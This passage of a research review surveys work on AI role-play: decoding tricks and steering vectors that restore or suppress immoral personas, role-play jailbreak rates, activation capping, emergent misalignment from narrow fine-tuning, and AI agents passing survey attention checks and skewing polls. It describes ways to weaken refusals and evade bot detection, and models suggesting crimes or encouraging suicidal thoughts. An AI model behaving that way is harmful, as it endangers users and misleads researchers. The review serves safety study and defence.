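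That is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it, and parts of their data do not fit it well. Quality dropped most between flawed heroes and egoists, and only a further 0.09 between egoists and people who set out to hurt others. If harm were the main obstacle, one would expect the last drop to be larger. Penalties for individual traits were also close together, averaging 3.41 for negative traits and 3.16 for positive ones. The penalty for loyalty in a moral paragon was 3.43, slightly more than the 3.39 for manipulativeness in a villain. Villains may also simply be harder to write, and there are fewer to learn from. They made up 2.6% of the characters in the collection the researchers sampled from.

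Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, come closer to testing the cause. They wrote profiles for 211 characters and compared five open models. A character's fame and the profile's format (list or narrative) made little difference, but immoral characters scored worse in every model. Scores also dropped sharply when they rewrote moral profiles to be immoral and changed nothing else of importance, so the effect comes from the character's morals, not some other feature of the cast.

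They then compared two versions of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies where one is marked as better. Fidelity to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67, while fidelity to immoral characters fell by almost half, from 13.44 to 7.01. This is the best evidence so far that alignment training itself makes models worse at playing villains, though it comes from a single family of models. Alignment training accounts for only part of the gap between moral and immoral characters. Averaged over all the measures of quality, immoral characters trailed by 4.53 points before preference training and by 7.63 after it.

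### Restoring the villain

Jun and colleagues went on to restore what the training had suppressed, without retraining the model. At each step of writing, a language model gives every possible next word a score. Their method computes these scores twice, once with the full character profile ($z^{\text{pos}}$) and once with a profile from which the immoral parts are missing ($z^{\text{neg}}$). It then exaggerates the difference:

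$$\tilde{z} = z^{\text{pos}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{pos}} - z^{\text{neg}})$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose the model is choosing a schemer's next word. "Trust" scores 2.5 with the full profile and 3.0 with the cleaned one, while "use" scores 2.0 with the full profile and 0.5 with the cleaned one. Ordinarily the model would choose "trust", but after the adjustment "trust" scores 2.0 and "use" scores 3.5. The immoral parts of the profile had already raised "use" relative to "trust", but not enough to change the choice.

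Fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3 8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small. Fidelity to moral characters changed little. The increase is plainly an improvement for anyone writing a thriller or a game.

The decline in safety looks small on the measure the researchers chose, which was the share of dialogue lines that a separate model, Llama Guard, flagged as unsafe. For immoral characters, that share more than doubled in both models but stayed below 1%, rising from 0.30% to 0.69% in Qwen3 and from 0.22% to 0.50% in Mistral.

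Those lines came from scenes in which models talked to other models, and such scenes rarely include a request for real help with a crime. The measurement therefore shows that restored villains seldom volunteer dangerous material, but not what they would do if a user asked for it. The check also looked at one line at a time, so it could not detect persuasion that builds up over a long conversation, as Jun and colleagues acknowledge. Deceit is a particular worry here because a charming character is more useful to a fraudster than one who shouts.

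Comparison with a safety method suggests that a trade-off between role-play and refusals is likely. Zhao and colleagues tried ROSE, which uses similar arithmetic for the opposite purpose. It compares the model's normal scores with its scores under bad instructions, and makes the words that score higher under the bad instructions less likely. ROSE brought the refusal rate of Llama's characters back to 94.48%, almost the original level, but lowered their role-play score from 26.62 to 23.67. A method that moves the model along a single scale between the character and the well-behaved assistant probably does weaken one as it strengthens the other. DASE avoided this by adding examples of how a given character would refuse.

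Restoring the villain therefore improves the role-play but probably also reduces safety, by an unknown amount. Alignment had suppressed the goals and morals in a character's profile most, while traits such as extraversion had come through fairly well. Goals and morals are presumably also what determine whether a character helps with a crime. Jun and colleagues accept that their method has dual-use potential and that a malicious user could exploit a more faithful immoral character. They did not measure how often the restored villains gave useful answers to harmful requests, which would show how much the method reduces safety.

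## Studies of model internals: finding and steering a persona

Jun and colleagues strengthened a villain by adjusting the scores of possible next words at the end of a model's computation. Other researchers intervene earlier, in the numbers the model uses to compute those scores. They have found patterns there that correspond to character traits and to the assistant persona, and they can change a model's behavior without retraining it by adding or subtracting these patterns. This can keep a model in its default persona, which makes role-play attacks fail more often. The same method can also weaken safeguards, but it requires access to the model's internals.

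### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts it based on the surrounding text. The numbers at any point in this process are called the model's activations.

A direction is a fixed pattern of changes across the whole list of activations, such as raising the first number by two while lowering the second by one. If activations shift in the same direction whenever a model flatters its user, researchers can use that direction to measure flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system for representing words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen".

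### From a description to a vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, applied this idea to character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a trait, and their method can derive one from the trait's name and a short description.

As Lambert explains, a large model first writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of instruction. For each answer, the researchers record the activations at a chosen layer and average them over the answer's tokens. Finally, they average over all the answers in each group and subtract one result from the other:

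$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

Here $S^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $S^-$ is the set that do not, and each $a$ is the average activation for one answer. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations, $h$, at every token it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose flattering answers average (3, 1) and candid answers average (1, 2), so the difference $v$ is (2, −1). In a new conversation the activations are (2, 2). Adding $\alpha v$ with $\alpha = -0.5$ gives (1, 2.5), which is closer to the candid average, and the flattery weakens. Changing the sign of $\alpha$ gives (3, 1.5), which is closer to the flattering average, and the flattery grows.

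Chen and colleagues tested vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) on two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The position of the activations along a vector at the end of the user's prompt predicted how strongly the trait would show in the reply, so an operator could catch a problem before the model began to reply. The researchers also used the vectors to detect changes of character after fine-tuning and to flag individual training examples likely to cause such changes, including some that ordinary content filters missed.

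Researchers can correct an unwanted trait in two ways. They can subtract its vector while the model is in use, or they can add the vector during fine-tuning, which is called preventative steering. Because the added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, training does less to build the trait into the weights. The researchers then remove the vector, which should leave the model without the trait.

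Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on a test of general knowledge, but such a test does not measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked this on the same two models and the larger Qwen2.5 14B. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, with steering at strengths from 0 to 3.

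Steering with the hallucination vector at full strength cut the success rate of attacks on one standard test from 72.3% to 4.4% in the smaller Qwen and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama. The models still hallucinated, scoring 70% or above for the trait. Much of the safety gain may have come from repairing damage done in training. Without steering, attacks succeeded against Llama 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data had probably made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

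The sycophancy vector reduced its own trait more but had mixed effects on safety. In Llama, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test, while safety improved slightly on a second. Each figure comes from a single training run, so changes this small could be noise.

Steering a model while it is in use can have larger side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), an audit of six open models, found that in one case, steering towards a trait with no obvious link to harm raised the success rate of attacks from 4% to 42%. Vectors weakened safety more when they overlapped with the direction that governs refusal, and removing the overlapping part reduced the damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to learn which part of a vector weakens safety and remove it while keeping the intended effect.

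*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many different directions can have the same effect on behaviour. Successful steering therefore does not prove that researchers have found *the* representation of a trait, and a monitor that tracks one direction might miss a similar change along another.

### Mapping the characters a model can play

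*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines whole characters instead of single traits. It investigates where the default assistant sits among all the characters a model can play, using three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers. A judge model rated how fully each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not. They averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for the role, and did the same for the model answering as itself.

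They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies, ranked from most variation to least. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the professional end. In these models, the main difference between characters is how much they resemble the assistant.

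Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they steered models along it. They told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, its answer named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, but when they steered it away from the assistant, its answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Strong steering in that direction made Gemma and Llama produce mystical, theatrical prose.

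They also tried 1,100 role-play attacks, which succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the personas, the same kinds of question drew harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant made the attacks much less successful, usually without an outright refusal. For example, when steered, Llama suggested boycotts instead of sabotage after being asked to play an eco-extremist and say how to disrupt businesses.

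Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Are My Names* that a role does not entirely replace the assistant. They studied Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which match a recognisable concept. When the model played a role, it kept a core of features associated with the assistant, but the characters in stories it wrote lacked that core. The core kept during role-play may help explain why models can learn to refuse in character. However, the study's four roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and a model playing a murderer might keep fewer of the assistant's features.

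### Which conversations cause drift

To study persona drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience caused drift, while requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models close to the assistant persona.

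Where a reply fell on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on where the model had been before. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. In one conversation, a role-play attack got Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. After several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen returned to the assistant's usual range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

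Distance from the assistant was moderately correlated with harm (between 0.39 and 0.52). Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Further out, the amount of harm depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The copies of Llama fine-tuned as Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger differed in the same way. Leaving the assistant persona seems to remove a protection, and the new character's morals then affect how harmful the replies are.

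Coding may be less stable than these short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused a real coding session of 1,242 turns at various points and asked 23 models unrelated questions. Seventeen of the models sounded less like an assistant than they did after meaningless filler of the same length, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language.

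That is a fairly harmless change of manner. Lu and colleagues instead measured activations and harmful replies, so both results could be right. Ding and colleagues also found that one short exchange, which reminded the model of its identity and showed the expected style of answer, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tested.

### Capping the drift

Steering a model towards the assistant all the time risks reducing its abilities, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the work. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model has drifted too far:

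$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the position of the activations along it, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on the position. If the threshold is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of $v$ and brings the position up to 5.

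The researchers set the threshold near the typical value for ordinary assistant replies and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary). Overall performance did not fall on four tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Capping also helped in conversations where nobody was attacking the model. In one, Llama gradually presented itself as the sole companion of a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model identified the distress and suggested contacting other people.

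These results show that a consistent default persona can itself be a partial safeguard. If 65% to 88% of attacks initially succeed, cutting that rate by 60% still leaves about 26% to 35% succeeding. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using the same tests they report results on, so new attacks might show a smaller benefit. None of the models was at the frontier even when the paper came out, and none used the extended reasoning that newer systems do.

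The cap may also make models worse at legitimate role-play, which none of the four ability tests measured. Steering towards the assistant made models less likely to take on roles, and the assistant's cheerful manner already makes it a poor simulated patient. A company could reasonably cap a general chatbot and leave the cap off a clinical training tool, but the tool would need some other protection.

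### Persona features in misbehaving models

Fine-tuning can change a model's character more lastingly than a conversation can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 incorrectly answered questions, each set from a single field. One copy, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Betley and colleagues had earlier discovered this effect, known as emergent misalignment, by training a model to write insecure code.

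To find the cause, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's activity before and after the training. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. The one with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. In chats, it activates strongly on jailbreaks in which the user tells the model to adopt a persona.

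Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies reduced their misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the problem. The feature also links role-play attacks to damage from fine-tuning, since both activate it.

The feature also gave early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while behavioural tests found no misalignment until the bad share reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. After just 35 training steps on correct code, a model misaligned by insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

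OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, suppressing protective features like this one in the original model had, for many of them, only a limited ability to make it misbehave, so in this case steering helps defenders more than attackers.

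### Who can use these methods

Steering requires reading and changing a model's activations while it runs. For a commercial model such as GPT-4o, only the company and people it gives access to can do this, because ordinary customers just send and receive text. An outsider who reads about the toxic persona feature cannot amplify it. They can still write a persona prompt, but people did that before the paper appeared. OpenAI can use the feature to check new training runs, so for models of this kind the published methods clearly help defenders more than attackers.

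Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls every layer of it, so they can add a harmful vector or leave out a protective cap. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that simple arithmetic on the activations is enough to bypass safety training, though it also suggests using the same signals to detect a model drifting into unsafe behaviour. Training a stable character into the weights at least means that the download includes the protection. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that training for beneficial traits produced improvements that lasted under adversarial pressure. However, someone with the weights can still retrain the model to change those traits.

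That ability to retrain is also a reason not to overstate the danger of publishing steering methods. Fine-tuning on role-play data can already weaken refusals, and Lambert reports that fine-tuning shapes character better than steering does. Steering mostly lets people who misuse open models do what they could do anyway, with fewer resources and more room to adjust the effect. The Assistant Axis seems to offer them little, since steering away from the assistant persona made role-play attacks only slightly more successful.

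Publishing finished vectors for harmful traits is riskier than publishing the method, because finished vectors save the user the work of deriving them. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, put a full search at about ten hours of processor time per trait, which is modest. But the search does not always work. When they tested 53 traits in two open models, one of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the examples needed for an "evil" vector. They eventually obtained the vector another way, and decided to release their harmless materials but withhold the safety-sensitive ones.

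Even a vector made for defence may need such care. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which strengthens refusals in open models, warns that reversing the sign of its directions can weaken refusals, and recommends controlled access and staged disclosure. Vectors for ordinary roles are better candidates for open release. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, achieved 68% of a purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy in one model and 98% in another. Developers can put vectors like these to use, whereas a finished "evil" vector would give most of them little they could not derive themselves.

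## Simulated users and survey respondents

Inventing a survey respondent takes only a commercial model and about a page of instructions, whereas amplifying a trait inside a model requires access to its weights. Social scientists and market researchers invent respondents openly, to save the time and cost of interviewing people. Someone who fills in paid surveys for a living, or who wants to skew a poll, can do it secretly. The secret use is often easier because a fake respondent only has to seem like a plausible person, while researchers need simulated respondents whose answers match those of the real population.

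### A respondent that passes the checks

Most online surveys use panels of people who have signed up to answer questions for small payments. Researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to screen out careless people and simple bots. Westwood (2025) tested whether a language model could pass these checks in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*.

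For each survey, Westwood's program randomly generated a person's age, gender, race, education, income, home state and party, using weights based on census estimates. OpenAI's o4-mini, which is much less capable than the models now on sale, then answered each question using this profile and its earlier answers. The program used the same general prompt for every survey, with no guidance on particular questions.

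Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, with a new simulated person every time. The model made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. One question told humans to type one number and language models to type a different one. An instruction to answer as a person was enough to make the model give the human answer every time, and most of the other models Westwood tried did the same.

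The profile and the memory kept the answers consistent. An 88-year-old grandmother reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because hers were grown. Average rent rose with income, from $591 a month in the lowest bracket to $2,154 in the highest. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers directly, without entering them into a survey website. The 99.8% therefore measures the quality of the answers and provides little evidence of whether a website would have noticed a program filling in the form.

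Westwood then told the model to favour one party while still reporting the persona's own party accurately. On a question about the 2028 presidential election, the Republican share was 38.3% with no such instruction, 97.3% with a pro-Republican instruction and 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The mix of party affiliations hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the sample's partisan balance would have seen nothing wrong.

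The model could also distort an experiment without being told to. In an earlier study of American attitudes to war, 50% of people supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% supported one on a democracy. Among Westwood's synthetic respondents, the figures were 57% and 23%, a gap almost four times as large. The model could usually identify what the study was about, and Westwood concludes that it produced the result the researchers were looking for. A model that only exaggerates typical opinions might produce the same gap. Either way, the data would look like unusually strong support for the hypothesis.

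### How many false answers change a poll

Suppose a poll of 1,600 people puts candidate A on 48% and candidate B on 47%. That is 768 supporters against 752, a lead of 16 people. Sixteen false answers for B produce a tie, and one more puts B ahead by 769 to 768. For a sample of $n$ people and a lead of $L$ (here 0.01), the number of false answers, $k$, has to satisfy

$$k > nL$$

Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls, with an average of 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate led. In a poll of average size, the formula gives those numbers for leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the price at about five cents an answer, so 52 answers would cost about $2.60.

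A one-point lead in a poll of this size is well within sampling error, so a careful reader would treat it as a tie. Westwood estimated that it would take 55 to 97 false answers to produce a lead outside the margin of error, which is still at most about 6% of a sample.

These counts assume that the false accounts get sampled. If a panel has 100,000 members and invites them at random, an attacker would have to register about 1,050 false accounts to get 17 false answers into a sample of 1,617. Fewer would be enough if the false accounts accepted invitations more often than real people. Westwood acknowledges this obstacle. He expects surveys with open enrolment to be the most at risk, and those that choose people by postal address or random phone number to be more or less immune.

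### Do false respondents get into surveys?

Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey once somebody gives it the link, but Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that he never tested whether an agent could join a panel and stay on it. Panels such as Prolific also check identities and devices and compare a member's behaviour across many surveys. The objection is sound, although one of the five critics works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and PNAS, which published Westwood's article, rejected their reply. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly right, because he released the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into a survey.

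In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 possible tests for AI into one survey. They first gave it to 211 people in person to find out how often real people fail. Several tests were useless because AI agents passed them or too many people failed them. The researchers kept the best five and counted any respondent who failed at least one as possible AI.

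| Where the respondents came from | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Some of these failures will be people. Someone at home can paste in text or look up an answer, which is harder to do in front of a research assistant. The samples were also small, between 76 and 205 people per platform, and Prolific's rate was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person one. The rate for Mechanical Turk is too high to explain away like this. (It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.)

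*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, an April 2026 preprint led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, gives lower figures. Among 5,200 respondents, the researchers detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less from every other platform. Most of the flagged answers were poor, which suggests old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people in a trial. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify this because Prolific has not released the tool.

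The two studies disagree about how common the problem is, but both find it concentrated on Mechanical Turk. Neither supports the idea that agents like Westwood's have already overrun online research. Other evidence of infiltration has not held up well. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggested that bots might be present in one of its Prolific datasets, but the researchers now accept a critic's demonstration that their markers could not establish this.

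These counts would miss an agent good enough to pass the tests, so Zhang and colleagues tried to beat their own tests. They gave commercial agents an enhanced version of Westwood's prompt and asked outside experts to build agents without seeing the survey. The tests detected all of these agents working alone. With a person helping, one commercial agent went undetected a third of the time, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed.

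An expert who knew all five tests and could practise against them built an agent that the tests never caught, though the expert did not attempt one of them because that would have meant breaking web browsers' terms. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 when participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody could make a living this way. But the cost would not deter someone trying to change a poll, who could buy 17 answers for about $106, plus the cost of the accounts. The tests also work much better when the people building agents have not seen them, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing them.

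Real panel members who ask a chatbot for help may currently be a bigger problem than agents. Westwood cites a study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with such a question, although copying does not prove that they used AI. Identity checks would not help, because these panel members are genuine.

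### Learning to write like a user

Ordinary chatbots have a recognisable prose style that text detectors can look for. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models that lack this style. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations, then fine-tuned two base models to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far. The larger model, UserLM-8b, has 8 billion parameters.

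The models were useful for their intended purpose, testing assistants on more realistic users. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on a set of mathematics and programming tasks when it also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user. UserLM-8b phrased things less directly and sometimes left out details or added demands.

Naous and colleagues also ran 2,000 opening messages from each model through Pangram, a leading detector of AI-written text. It estimates how likely it is that a person wrote a message, and the table shows each model's average out of 100.

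| Writer | Average "human-written" score |
|---|---|
| Real users | 90.15 |
| UserLM-8b | 80.21 |
| UserLM-1b | 78.96 |
| USP-8b (an earlier model trained to write as a user) | 77.73 |
| GPT-4o, told to act as a user | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, told to act as a user | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, told to act as a user | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to act as a user | 0.04 |

Instructions to keep messages short and make the occasional typo did almost nothing to hide the bottom four models, while fine-tuning on real users' messages was effective. Fine-tuning worked less well on a model already trained as an assistant, and a version of UserLM-8b that started from one scored only 56.54.

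An average of 80 does not mean that Pangram missed 80% of the messages, and Naous and colleagues tested only this detector. They suggest that detectors have mostly learned to recognise the way assistants write. If so, a detector trained on the output of user models might recognise that output, and the researchers call for work on this. They released UserLM-8b publicly and warned that detectors do not easily recognise its text and that it probably lacks the usual safety training.

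Westwood's respondent was an instructed assistant, so Pangram might have recognised its prose. But most of the written answers he prints are one sentence long, and Naous and colleagues only tested messages of at least 50 tokens, to give the detector enough text. A survey company could not rely on a text detector for answers that short.

### How well simulated people match real ones

Some of the best results for honest simulation come from long interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and other researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, and completed personality tests and economic games. The interviewees had done the same tasks twice, two weeks apart.

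On the General Social Survey, the agents scored 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this is a normalised figure:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the agent matches}}{\text{share of their own answers that the person repeats}}$$

If a woman repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later, an agent with a normalised accuracy of 85% matches 68% of her answers. Agents given only people's demographics scored about 70%, so the interviews added roughly 15 points.

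Matching most of someone's answers is also easier than it sounds. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, an agent that always answers yes is right 80% of the time, even if it has no information about who answers no. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used a more demanding test. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries, including each person's values. For each profile, the models answered 15 attitude questions that the person had also answered.

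The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the person they were playing, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile. The real people's answers correlated with that average at 0.44, so the simulated people were more typical of their groups than the actual members were.

Profiles explained 19% of the variation in people's answers. The variation due to profiles was 2.4 to 3.2 times as large in the models' answers. Asking a model the same question again restored little of the missing individuality, adding only 12% of the variation that profiles leave unexplained in people's answers.

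The simulated opinions also fitted together too neatly. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of answers has. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, the ratio is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

$D$ would be 15 for 15 unrelated and equally variable questions, and 1 if a single left–right scale determined every answer. It was 9.67 for people's answers, 5.03 for Gemini's and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini's.

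Both of those models are small, but the same fault appears in many others. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. The models' personas held views that were much more tightly connected than real people's, and more dependent on demographics. Models underestimate how often real people combine views such as support for stricter gun laws and support for less immigration.

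More detailed personas help only partly. Gordon and other researchers at Prolific surveyed 996 Americans, interviewed them with an AI, and tried to reproduce their survey answers with a language model. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating the 996 people from their demographics produced three times the error of asking the model how the public as a whole would answer. Adding the interview transcripts halved the loss of variety in the answers but was still no more accurate than asking about the public as a whole. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of a single answer cut the error by 35% to 48%. A second sample of real people was more accurate than any of the simulations. Prolific sells access to real people and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Suchecki and Florès also found that simulated answers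 collapse towards typical ones.

Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that no amount of detail will be enough, because people behave differently in different situations. They prove, under two assumptions, that fixed personas cannot reproduce the part of behaviour specific to a population and its circumstances. Their result is compatible with the 15-point gain from Park's interviews, but it implies a limit to what longer interviews could achieve.

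Errors of this kind can mislead researchers even when the averages look right. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-question survey in place of Lithuanian employees. The best model scored 0.81 on a combined measure of similarity to human data, compared with 0.82 for a simple statistical model fitted to other employees and 0.89 for the same people's real answers. The synthetic data also showed significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none.

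Simulations predict the direction of an effect better than its size. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, counting an unchanged answer as half right. On questions withheld from its training, its error was 19% lower than if it had assigned the national figure to every group. An article from QUT, an Australian university, describes work in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and similar models could predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. A researcher could use such predictions to choose which of ten messages to test on real people. But in Prolific's study, one of the best methods for identifying the most popular answer was the worst at predicting how opinion was divided.

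### Believable people, wrong populations

Suppose 70% of the retired farmers in a region oppose a new wind farm and 30% support it. A model plays 100 of them and answers "oppose" every time. Each simulated farmer is believable, and a survey company could not reject any of them for giving that answer. But the combined result overestimates farmers' opposition by 30 percentage points.

The difference can be written as two conditions. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a real person with profile $x$ gives the answers $y$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives them. A false respondent only needs answers that are not too unlikely:

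$$P(y \mid x) > \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the point at which a reviewer would become suspicious. A simulated population needs the right mix of answers, including the unusual ones:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } y$$

Always choosing the most common answer is the safest way to meet the first condition, and it breaks the second.

An individual respondent invented by Westwood's program could be plausible, such as a 25-year-old tenant who dislikes chaos, but the respondents together did not resemble a real population. None of those under 30 owned their homes, while 94.3% of those over 65 did. The average score was 1.14 on a seven-point scale measuring desire for chaos in politics, partly because the model never agreed with two of the statements. Westwood did not claim to match a population, and aimed only for answers that a reasonable researcher would accept.

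Being too typical may help a false respondent avoid detection. Real people's answers stray further from their profiles, so a filter that removed odd combinations of profile and answers would probably remove real people first. Westwood similarly warns that harder puzzles could exclude people with less education or those answering in a second language. Consistency training rewards a model for fitting its description and does not reward it for reproducing the exceptions found among real people, so in surveys it is better suited to fraud than to measurement.

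False answers become easier to detect as their number grows. Westwood accepts that a sample made up entirely of his biased respondents would look fraudulent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that a simple classifier could separate every model's sample from the human one, with a median score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A survey company would rarely have a labelled set of fakes to train such a classifier on, and 17 false answers among 1,600 real ones would hardly affect the sample's overall pattern. But the lack of variety in false answers could expose someone who sells them by the thousand.

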